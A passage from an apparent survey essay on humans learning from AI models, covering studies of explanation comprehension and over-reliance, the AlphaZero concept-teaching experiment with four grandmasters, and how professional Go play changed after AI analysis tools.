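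A reader can take in many parts by grouping them. If 256 parts fall naturally into groups of four, repeated grouping by fours reduces them to 64 groups, then 16, then four, which fit in working memory. The groups have to mean something, and the reader needs practice to treat each one as a single thing. If the parts form no pattern, like chess pieces placed at random, even years of practice would help only a little. So almost no one is likely to understand an account with hundreds of parts at first sight. Later understanding should depend on how well the parts group and how long the reader studies them.

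Few experiments have tested cognitive load with explanations of models. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) discusses methods that explain a model's decisions by showing typical cases, and warns that too many cases quickly exceed a lay reader's working memory. It calls for studies with people to find a limit for such explanations, comparable to Miller's estimate of seven items for short-term memory.

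Extra material can reduce cognitive load when it explains something readers would otherwise have to work out in their heads. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports on 213 people working with an algorithm that searches for good settings by trial and error. They rated the task as less mentally demanding once they had explanations, and no format did significantly better than the others on overall load. Because the same people gave ratings at different stages, some of the reduction may have come from practice.

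### Measuring understanding

The price experiments measured understanding by whether people could predict the model's output (forward simulation) and whether they caught its large errors. People who saw the two-term formula were the best at predicting the output, but they were worse at noticing large errors than people whose model was hidden.

Transfer is a third measure. If the test questions closely resemble the examples, a person can do well by guessing that the model will answer roughly as it did before. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, draws its test questions from a different range than its examples, so that predicting well requires some grasp of how the model behaves.

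Simulation tests, in which people predict a model's output, are easy to design badly. An explanation may give away the model's answer, for example by listing the probability the model assigned to it. Or people may ignore the explanation, work out the correct answer themselves and assume the model got it right. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They tested people on cases they had not explained, and made sure the model was right on half of them. They also measured how well people could predict the model before seeing any explanations.

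Their participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether movie reviews were positive, and the other judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides forward simulation, Hase and Bansal used counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees the model's answer for one case and predicts its answer after a change to that case. Across five explanation methods, they found clear gains in only two places:

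- LIME, which lists the facts that mattered most to a decision and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on the income model by about 11 percentage points, from a starting average of 71 percent.
- A method that shows the most similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from 63 percent.

The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed smaller benefits. Some students also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the explanations by the time they had to make predictions, which is consistent with a limit on memory.

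Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate how well each explanation showed why the model had made its decision. The ratings had almost no relation to who would predict the model correctly. On the income model, the students gave a method that combined four kinds of explanation 5.1 out of 7, the second-highest rating, but it improved their accuracy by 0.3 points.

People misjudge their understanding of ordinary objects too. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a classic study by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt sure they knew how zippers and bicycles work until they had to explain them in detail. It cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

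Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants got 37 percent right on their own and 50 percent when they could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answer. They became more confident only after they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 49 percent.

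An explanation that helps people predict a model's answers isn't necessarily faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict how the models would answer altered questions. But earlier research had suggested that such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

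Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation. They are a particularly poor substitute in studies of cognitive load, since their limits on memory and attention differ from a person's.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

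Explanations did not affect accuracy on the visual puzzles, but they greatly improved it when Cohen and colleagues switched to logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. They gave 80 people an AI system that was right on 60 percent of the questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 percent, while people who also saw an AI-written explanation scored 72.5 percent, better than the AI. Those who saw explanations corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 percent for those who saw only the answers.

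Explanations probably helped with one task and not the other because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line, whereas checking a written explanation of a visual pattern may be about as hard as solving the puzzle. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had already tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Many researchers had blamed over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, on mental biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that people were weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither and just accept the answer.

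Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI in 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a path is much easier than searching a big maze.

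Vasconcelos and colleagues also gave some people the same path in words, as a list such as "left, up, right." The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but was no better than having no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

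When people have no practical way to check an AI's answer, an explanation can just persuade them to accept it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and math problems that were too hard for most of them, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. An explanation arguing for the answer made people accept more of the right answers, but also slightly more of the wrong ones. Arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers from about 53 to 47 percent. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

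In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that AI explanations had no significant effect on performance. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

The average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. This split matters for knowledge extraction because people who know less than the model have the most to learn from it, but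 are badly placed to judge when to overrule it.

But most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that a typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases. Only ten of the papers had conditions in which people learned the right answers. Explanations without this feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 standard deviations relative to the better of the person and the AI, while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.3. The gain is uncertain, and no study varied only the feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Even so, seeing 30 cases in an afternoon without learning the outcomes is very different from a doctor learning from a diagnostic model over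 a year of cases with known outcomes.

People also seem to get less from explanations than they could. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two experiments on judging text. It estimated that, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, making the best use of the explanations could have improved people's accuracy by roughly 10 percent in one experiment and 15 percent in the other.

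The price formula shows that people can fail to understand a model with only eight terms and nothing hidden. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar job for a few dollars, and the formula required only multiplication and addition, which they could do. Cutting six terms made the model easier to predict. Seeing the formula made people worse at judging unusual apartments, but this effect disappeared when they read a one-line warning or made their own estimate before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could also hide a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they did not test this. These are limits of attention and layout, which better design can reduce. Testing whether some ideas are too hard for people to grasp at all would require a model based on harder ideas than apartment pricing.

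## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to four grandmasters

AlphaZero's chess involves much harder ideas than apartment pricing, and the four grandmasters who tried to learn from it were among the best players in the world. Hewitt and colleagues note that each had won a world championship title in classical chess, blitz (a fast form of the game) or the women's championship.

Players had already learned from AlphaZero by studying its games, where they noticed habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. But Schut and colleagues point out that people who look through games mostly notice patterns that fit ideas they already have. The researchers instead searched inside the program for concepts, without using human labels, and then tried to teach these concepts to grandmasters.

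### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, as McGrath and colleagues describe it, combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates how the game will end. The search explores sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and revises the move probabilities. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, and the network learned to predict the results of those games and the search's revised probabilities.

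AlphaZero's search ends with a preferred line (a sequence of moves for both sides) and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the preference. For example, the preferred line might make White's pieces more active or avoid the loss of a piece. If the network represents that concept, its activations should differ consistently between preferred and rejected lines.

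### Turning a preference into a vector

Schut and colleagues first selected positions from AlphaZero's games that were likely to involve advanced ideas. They kept only those where the final program and a slightly weaker version, saved earlier in training, chose different moves. They found 3,974 such positions, according to the 2023 version of the study.

For each position, they compared the preferred line with clearly worse ones and looked for a vector, which is a list with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives a score. The vector has to score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected line at every step. Among the vectors that do this, the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs:

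minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the vector, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. Keeping the total small tends to make most of the vector's numbers zero, so it relies on only a few activations.

Suppose a layer had just two activations, with these values:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
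|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| After move 2 | 4 and 3 | 2 and 1 |

This example requires the preferred line to lead by at least 1, because a vector of zeros would score every position zero and still meet the condition as written. The vector (1, 1) meets this requirement, with scores of 4 against 3 after the first move and 7 against 3 after the second. The vector (0.5, 0) also works, with scores of 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2 against 1. Its total size is 0.5, compared with 2 for (1, 1), and no smaller vector works, so the method would select it and leave the second activation unused.

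Schut and colleagues searched layers including one with 16,384 activations, and they followed lines for up to ten steps. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off from it later, because each extra condition rules out more vectors that fit by chance. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers first tested the method on concepts people already know. In the 16,384-activation layer, the vectors met the conditions on 99 percent of new examples for kinds of chess piece, 92 percent for strategic themes, and 76 percent for concepts that programmers had built into the chess engine Stockfish. Strengthening the vector for a known strategic theme also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the program uses the concept as well as representing it.

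### Two filters

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected positions that fit it, which they call prototypes. Their "student" was the latest saved version from AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the final program on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the student had learned something from the prototypes beyond generally good chess. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

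The second filter tested whether each concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They extracted a list of basic directions from each set of activations, then tried to rebuild each concept's vector by combining directions from one list, then from the other. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with the machine directions, so a positive score means the machine directions rebuilt the concept more accurately. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, and 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates failed.

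Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter is the less convincing of the two. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games may fit them better for that reason alone. Grandmasters may also know and reject an idea that rarely appears in their games. Some broader evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. In the same layer, they produced activations spanning 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. Schut and colleagues treat this count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

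### Five hours of puzzles

The 2023 version thanks the four players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, in three phases:

1. They spent two hours choosing moves in four puzzles for each concept.
2. They spent an hour studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives.
3. They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

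Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including the repeats in the second phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed the reasoning was wrong.

The players had to work out each concept from the moves, without seeing a vector, a description of the concept or a label showing which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches often teach similarly, by setting students a series of puzzles on one theme. This method probably suits grandmasters especially well, since they already see groups of pieces as single chunks. Schut and colleagues suggest that weaker players might need a different kind of teaching.

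| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25 percent) | 24 of 51 (47 percent) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one improved only slightly. They had found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before any teaching, so the material was already partly familiar to them.

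Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. If each of the ten that changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, at least eight would have improved about 5.5 percent of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far luck could shift the average) of only 0.12. But a total of 11 extra puzzles from eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

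### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept in the first phase and two of four in the last. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster played White's ninth move by putting a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the center. AlphaZero moved the same bishop to g5.

There, Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. White seems to have achieved nothing, since the position is the one the grandmaster chose, except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

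But that pawn move weakens the defenses around Black's king. In one continuation, White's queen captures a pawn in the center, and Black moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. White loses the queen, which players conventionally value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White gets no quick win in return and goes on bringing out pieces. Even so, White stands better with Black's pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

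After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6," explaining that the move makes one of Black's plans less effective and that the advanced pawn gives White a target. Both are ordinary chess ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players have long used bishops to provoke weak pawn moves, and say that the potentially new element is the queen sacrifice. Neither the grandmaster's published comment nor the lines printed with the puzzle mention the sacrifice. The grandmaster evidently understood why the move was good, but may have relied only on ideas that human players already knew.

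### Did the players learn the concepts?

Hewitt and colleagues, including Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, describe the concepts as "alien, but learnable." But the players' scores could have risen without anyone learning a particular concept. An hour of looking at strange but strong moves may have taught them to distrust natural-looking ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which psychologists call priming, but argue that elite players already look for surprising moves routinely, so a reminder would help them less.

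A control group of players could have settled the question by spending the hour on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for the AI students but not for the grandmasters, who were few and had little time. They call the human study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

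Another complication is that at least one of the four players already knew AlphaZero's style well. Kramnik had analyzed its play for McGrath and colleagues' 2022 paper, which he coauthored.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the players lacked the concepts. It argues that people often spot a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something when calculating what follows. On this view, AlphaZero found the bishop move because it could calculate that the queen sacrifice worked, so its advantage would come from computing power and not from knowledge that people lack.

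Schut and colleagues support this with their observation that players in the final phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. But poor calculation can't explain the improvement by itself, since nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour. Poor calculation and priming together could explain it, if the players took odd moves more seriously and spent longer checking them.

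The scoring also treated AlphaZero's choice as the only right answer, even when other moves were just as valid. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that in one puzzle with several reasonable moves, AlphaZero's choice gave the players little to learn from. In another position, AlphaZero forced a draw, and a grandmaster objected that other moves also led to a draw with best play but gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero had trained only against itself, so its training didn't favor moves that are difficult for people to answer. A player who copied it there would score higher on the test but might win fewer games.

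As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. The closest experiments with players addressed different questions. For example, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) recruited 20 players, mostly through local chess clubs, to test AI help during play.

### Learning without a description

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop move, which they taught to the players, as using tactical threats to improve the placement of pieces and restrict the opponent, but they warn that this description may not capture it fully. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to push a pawn close to its own king, which players normally avoid. The researchers say it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles have in common.

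They tried to explain the new concepts further by drawing a graph that linked them to concepts that have human names. The graph linked the concept behind the bishop move to "space," meaning control of more of the board, and to "recapture." These links are only a rough guide, because the graph contained 29 percent of all possible links between concepts.

Teaching by example avoids the need to describe the concept. The examples are AlphaZero's real moves, so a faulty explanation cannot mislead the player. Four worked positions stood in for a vector with thousands of entries, and any player who learned the concept could take in that much. A beginner would also need years of chess lessons to learn from the same positions.

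The disadvantage of teaching by example is that nobody can tell exactly what a player learned. A player who solves two new puzzles may have grasped AlphaZero's concept or a simpler idea that gives the same moves. The player also can't explain the concept to someone else in a sentence, though they could show them the puzzles.

Language models have not yet solved this problem. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight models to explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another. The models had to answer with motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks, such as a lead in material. A good motif should be present in positions that follow the better move and absent from those that follow the worse one. It should also be absent from near misses, in which play begins with the better move but a later mistake loses the advantage.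 Press and Golubev scored each motif by its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

The best model averaged 17.3 percent when answering directly. Many of the motifs were superficial, such as the presence of a queen and a rook on each side, and applied equally to the near misses. Press and Golubev then had the models collect motifs that occur more often in winning positions and choose from them, which raised the best average to 29.6 percent. The measure is strict, but tossing a coin for every position would average about 35 percent.

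Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the ones from the collection in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, a lead that could be due to chance. They were not tested on what they had learned. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes a different approach by Princeton researchers, a language model called Queen that reads a chess network's activations and writes out a move with reasons.

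If the grandmasters did learn from the examples, the concepts lacked a good description because the tools were limited, not because the players couldn't understand them. Chess players may need new words for such ideas, as they once needed "fork" and "pin."

### The concepts nobody taught

The grandmasters never saw the concepts that failed the first filter, and these may include the ones that people can't learn.

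The filter probably discarded other kinds of vectors too. Some may have represented nothing useful, and others may have represented ideas that AlphaZero learns so early in training that every competent student already had them. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 percent to their rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many concepts a suitable student tried and failed to learn. Even such a failure would be weak evidence about what people can learn, because what is hard for an early version of AlphaZero may not be hard for people.

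The search also missed some concepts. It could find only those that a single vector can represent, and it looked for only one concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several.

Schut and colleagues conclude that one grandmaster probably did not learn a concept that involved giving up material for more space. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first phase, but in the final phase considered the right move and rejected it. The researchers suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. These possibilities correspond to the two limits, human comprehension and model transparency, but one player given four examples isn't enough evidence to distinguish them.

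Other research suggests that strong chess networks do move away from human concepts. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations as the program improved, then harder as it grew stronger still. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones.

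Both results fit the last part of Olah's curve, where the concepts of very capable models become alien. But they show only that human concepts describe these parts of the networks poorly. The deeper layers may contain ideas people could learn, ideas they couldn't, or just the calculations that turn an assessment of the position into a move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses newer tools to split the activations of such a network into features that could be used in another attempt at teaching.

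## Professional Go players before and after AI analysis tools

The grandmaster study had four players and no control group. Go provides a much larger, unplanned experiment. The first superhuman Go program showed people only its moves, but within two years other programs were also showing some of the calculation behind theirs. Complete records of professional games let researchers check whether players improved after each development.

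Go is a game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other.

### From AlphaGo's moves to Leela's percentages

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players had learned to avoid such moves because they let the opponent build territory along the side. AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000, but the program's search rated the move highly.

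An updated version then won 60 online games in a row against top players, including the reigning champion Ke Jie (Fortune, January 2017). In May 2017, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and retired the program. All these records contained only moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) recounts that players argued heatedly about the reasons for AlphaGo's choices. They could not find out what AlphaGo would have done if Lee had answered differently.

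Public programs changed this. Leela became at least as strong as the best humans with an update in February 2017, and the open-source Leela Zero followed in October. With a viewer such as Lizzie, players could load their own games and see, for any position:

- the moves the program considered promising, each with an estimated chance of winning
- the sequence of moves it expected to follow each one
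- each side's current chance of winning, and how it had changed during the game

They could also try a move of their own, see the program's answer, and read off how much the move had cost them.

### Measuring the distance from the program

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, collected 1.3 million moves from games that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and calculated

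gap = V(after the program's move) − V(after the player's move)

where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move leads to a 54 percent chance and the player's to 50 percent, the gap is 4 points. A different move that is almost as good produces a gap close to zero, so the measure captures more than how often people match the program. The average gap was 3.52 points, but half of all moves had a gap of 1.68 or less, so a minority of bad moves raised the average.

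Players learned from Leela Zero and were also scored against it, so they might have scored better by picking up its quirks without playing any better. But in the 2020 version of the study, players who won their games against other people had smaller gaps than those who lost (3.43 points against 3.88), so the measure tracks something that helps people win.

For 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the gap between professional players and AI barely changed. It then narrowed markedly after the release of Leela Zero, almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues concluded that professionals learned from seeing the program's reasoning rather than from its moves alone.

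### Players without access

South Korea's military service provided a comparison group. Young men serve for 18 to 24 months, mostly on base, where professional players lacked the time and the powerful computers needed to study with Go programs. The gap for players in the military showed no lasting improvement. After Leela Zero's release, the gap shrank by 0.278 points more for players with access than for those in the military. Military service alone probably doesn't explain this, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, had not fallen significantly behind.

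This comparison is good evidence that access to programs helped, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves had not helped. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, players outside the military gained 0.076 points on those inside, with a standard error of 0.133. The true difference could plausibly have been between a gain of 0.34 points and a loss of 0.18, a range that includes the 0.278-point gain seen later.

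Leela was already showing winning chances during the last eight months of the period that Shin and colleagues treat as one when AI tools offered only moves. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) dates the change from Leela's February 2017 update and finds that play improved soon afterward. But AlphaGo's 60 online games had appeared only weeks before that update, so they may have contributed to the improvement.

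Choi and colleagues' 2021 draft covers the first 30 moves of 25,033 games by professionals from several countries. Before Leela's update, an average move was 2.47 points worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterward, the difference shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the improvement adds up to roughly 11 points per opening. The worst mistake in a game also shrank by 4 to 7 points. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where there was less interest in Go programs. The published version, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses 749,190 moves and also finds significant improvement, especially early in the game.

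### Copying or learning?

Players could have improved just by memorizing the programs' openings. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), using KataGo, a newer program, to evaluate 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

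Researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. This move should come later as the records grow, but it began to come earlier, which means that players were departing from known sequences sooner.

Their new moves also got better. Before superhuman programs, a move that departed from all earlier games was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After those programs appeared, it was 0.09 points worse.

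Several results count against pure memorization:

- About 60 percent of the moves in the data differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too.
- Play improved in moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games had become unique by move 21.
- Players gave better answers after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorized sequence would no longer apply.
- The rise in novelty remained after the researchers added 600,000 program moves to the earlier records, so that copied sequences were less likely to count as new.

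The first result is the least persuasive, because the displays show several good moves and a player can memorize the second-best. The next two rule out the possibility that players are reciting whole openings, but not that they are reusing parts of them. A player can learn a corner sequence at home and use it on move 30 of a game that nobody has played before. Still, the player has to judge whether the sequence suits the rest of the board without a program's help. Applying what they have learned to new positions is a form of knowledge extraction, even if they learned much of it as fragments.

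### What the displays leave out

The word "reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero displays. Like AlphaZero, Leela Zero combines a neural network with a search, and it displays selected results of that search. It does not show the network's activations or which features of a position led the network to rate it at 54 percent rather than 45.

Testing moves in an analysis program gives partial transparency at most. It resembles the bakery tool that added rain to the input and recorded how the forecast changed. A player who wonders why the program ignores a threat can play out the threat on the screen and see how the program responds. The result applies to one position, and the player has to work out the general idea.

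A Go analysis program can list strong continuations after AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol and estimate how much worse the alternatives would have been, but this output does not explain the general idea behind the move.

### Reasoning or practice?

The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that players improved because they could see the AI's reasoning. In online forums, he noticed that players used the analysis tool Lizzie mainly to find moves where their winning chances suddenly dropped, so they could work on their biggest mistakes. He suggests that open programs helped by letting people take in huge amounts of strong play, which trained their pattern recognition directly. Reasoning may even have held players back, because human rules of thumb simplify the game.

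A strong amateur replied that casual players are a poor guide to how professionals study. The amateur argued that seeing a single move teaches little, because a small change nearby can make another move best. But a player with a program can try the reply that seems to refute the move, see that the reply fails because of one particular stone, and know what to look for next time. The amateur added that this might still be pattern recognition, but learned from better examples.

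Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, seems to learn both from AI estimates of winning chances and by trying to understand the AI's moves. In an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, he said that a fall in winning chances from 60 to 40 percent marks an error, and that such figures had made the old post-game discussions "almost meaningless." He also spends his mornings following KataGo's suggestions and rearranging the stones to understand them, according to Live in the Future.

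Research on chess offers some support for Karlsson. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of the 1980s, when West German players had chess computers and Soviet players did not. The West Germans improved more, and the computers helped only players weaker than the machines. Practice against a stronger opponent may therefore be useful even without a detailed display.

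The Go studies can't settle the argument because players gained several features at once. Leela Zero offered unlimited games, a score for each of a player's own moves, and continuations to explore, while players in the military had none of these. A proper test would give similar players the same program in three versions, one showing only its move, one adding the winning chances, and one adding the continuations. Even if Karlsson is right, players needed more than AlphaGo had given them, because they could find a mistake by a drop in winning chances only if the program displayed those chances.

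### Why strong players may learn more

A ten-move continuation is useful only to someone who can see what it achieves. Professionals can see this more easily because they take in familiar groups of stones as single chunks. In terms of the three lengths, they can absorb a longer account (a larger B) and need less background explained (a smaller L\*). Expertise can therefore overcome a comprehension limit without any change to the program.

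In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They studied standard patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most popular pattern after Leela's release had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7 percent of all patterns played.

The top tenth of players took up this pattern more than the bottom tenth did. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those top players used and 52.6 percent of those the bottom group used. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize, take in and use new knowledge, which depends on what a person already knows. Because Go programs do not explain why a pattern is good, players must work out the reasons themselves, which stronger players do better.

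Players can play a pattern without understanding it. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) describes professionals who train to reproduce AI moves even when the reasoning behind them remains unclear. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on later moves, which would happen whether they had understood the patterns or only memorized them. Stronger players adopted more of the programs' play, but the reason could be motivation as well as comprehension. Top players may study with programs more, and they often face opponents who have prepared the same patterns.

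In the 2021 draft, players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more per move than older ones, which suggests that prior knowledge was not all that mattered. Some of the older professionals' experience consisted of habits that the programs showed to be mistaken. Younger players had fewer habits to give up and were probably more willing to try the new tools. Expertise seems to help most when players can use it to interpret the program's move sequences and are also willing to discard parts of it.

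### Fewer ways to begin

As players adopted the new patterns, their games became more alike. The four most common patterns made up about 8 to 13 percent of the total before Leela and as much as 37 percent afterward. Choi and colleagues also found that the chance of two randomly picked patterns being the same rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

The change looks smaller in a longer, less detailed record of play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and the main families of openings were still those established in the twentieth century. Two moves are a much coarser measure than eight, so both results can be true. Programs that learned without human games also settled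 on openings much like the human ones. People apparently already had the broad outlines of the opening right and learned from the programs how to improve the details.

### The gap that remains

The best human players are still far weaker than the programs. Beheim notes that no person has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into expected results, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

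Some of this gap must come from calculation. Professionals improved in the opening, where similar positions recur, but Shin and colleagues found no improvement in each player's moves 51 to 140. By then, the players are fighting at close quarters and each game is different. A person can't learn to search thousands of continuations in such a position by watching a program do it.

But a lack of improvement in the middle game doesn't prove there was nothing to learn. General ideas about fighting would apply even to positions that never recur. A transparency limit or a comprehension limit could have kept players from learning those ideas. Too little repetition could also explain the lack of improvement. Choi and colleagues point out that 100 practice games give a player about 100 chances to study similar opening moves, but only one chance to study each later position.

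Access to a stronger program doesn't always produce a sudden improvement in human play. Bilalić and colleagues analyzed 11.6 million moves by elite chess players and found no clear benefit to the best of them from the neural-network engines of the late 2010s. Chess players had already been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade, whereas the best Go program before AlphaGo was rated around 2,000, far below human professionals. Much of the sudden gain in Go may therefore have come from professionals training with a program stronger than themselves for the first time.

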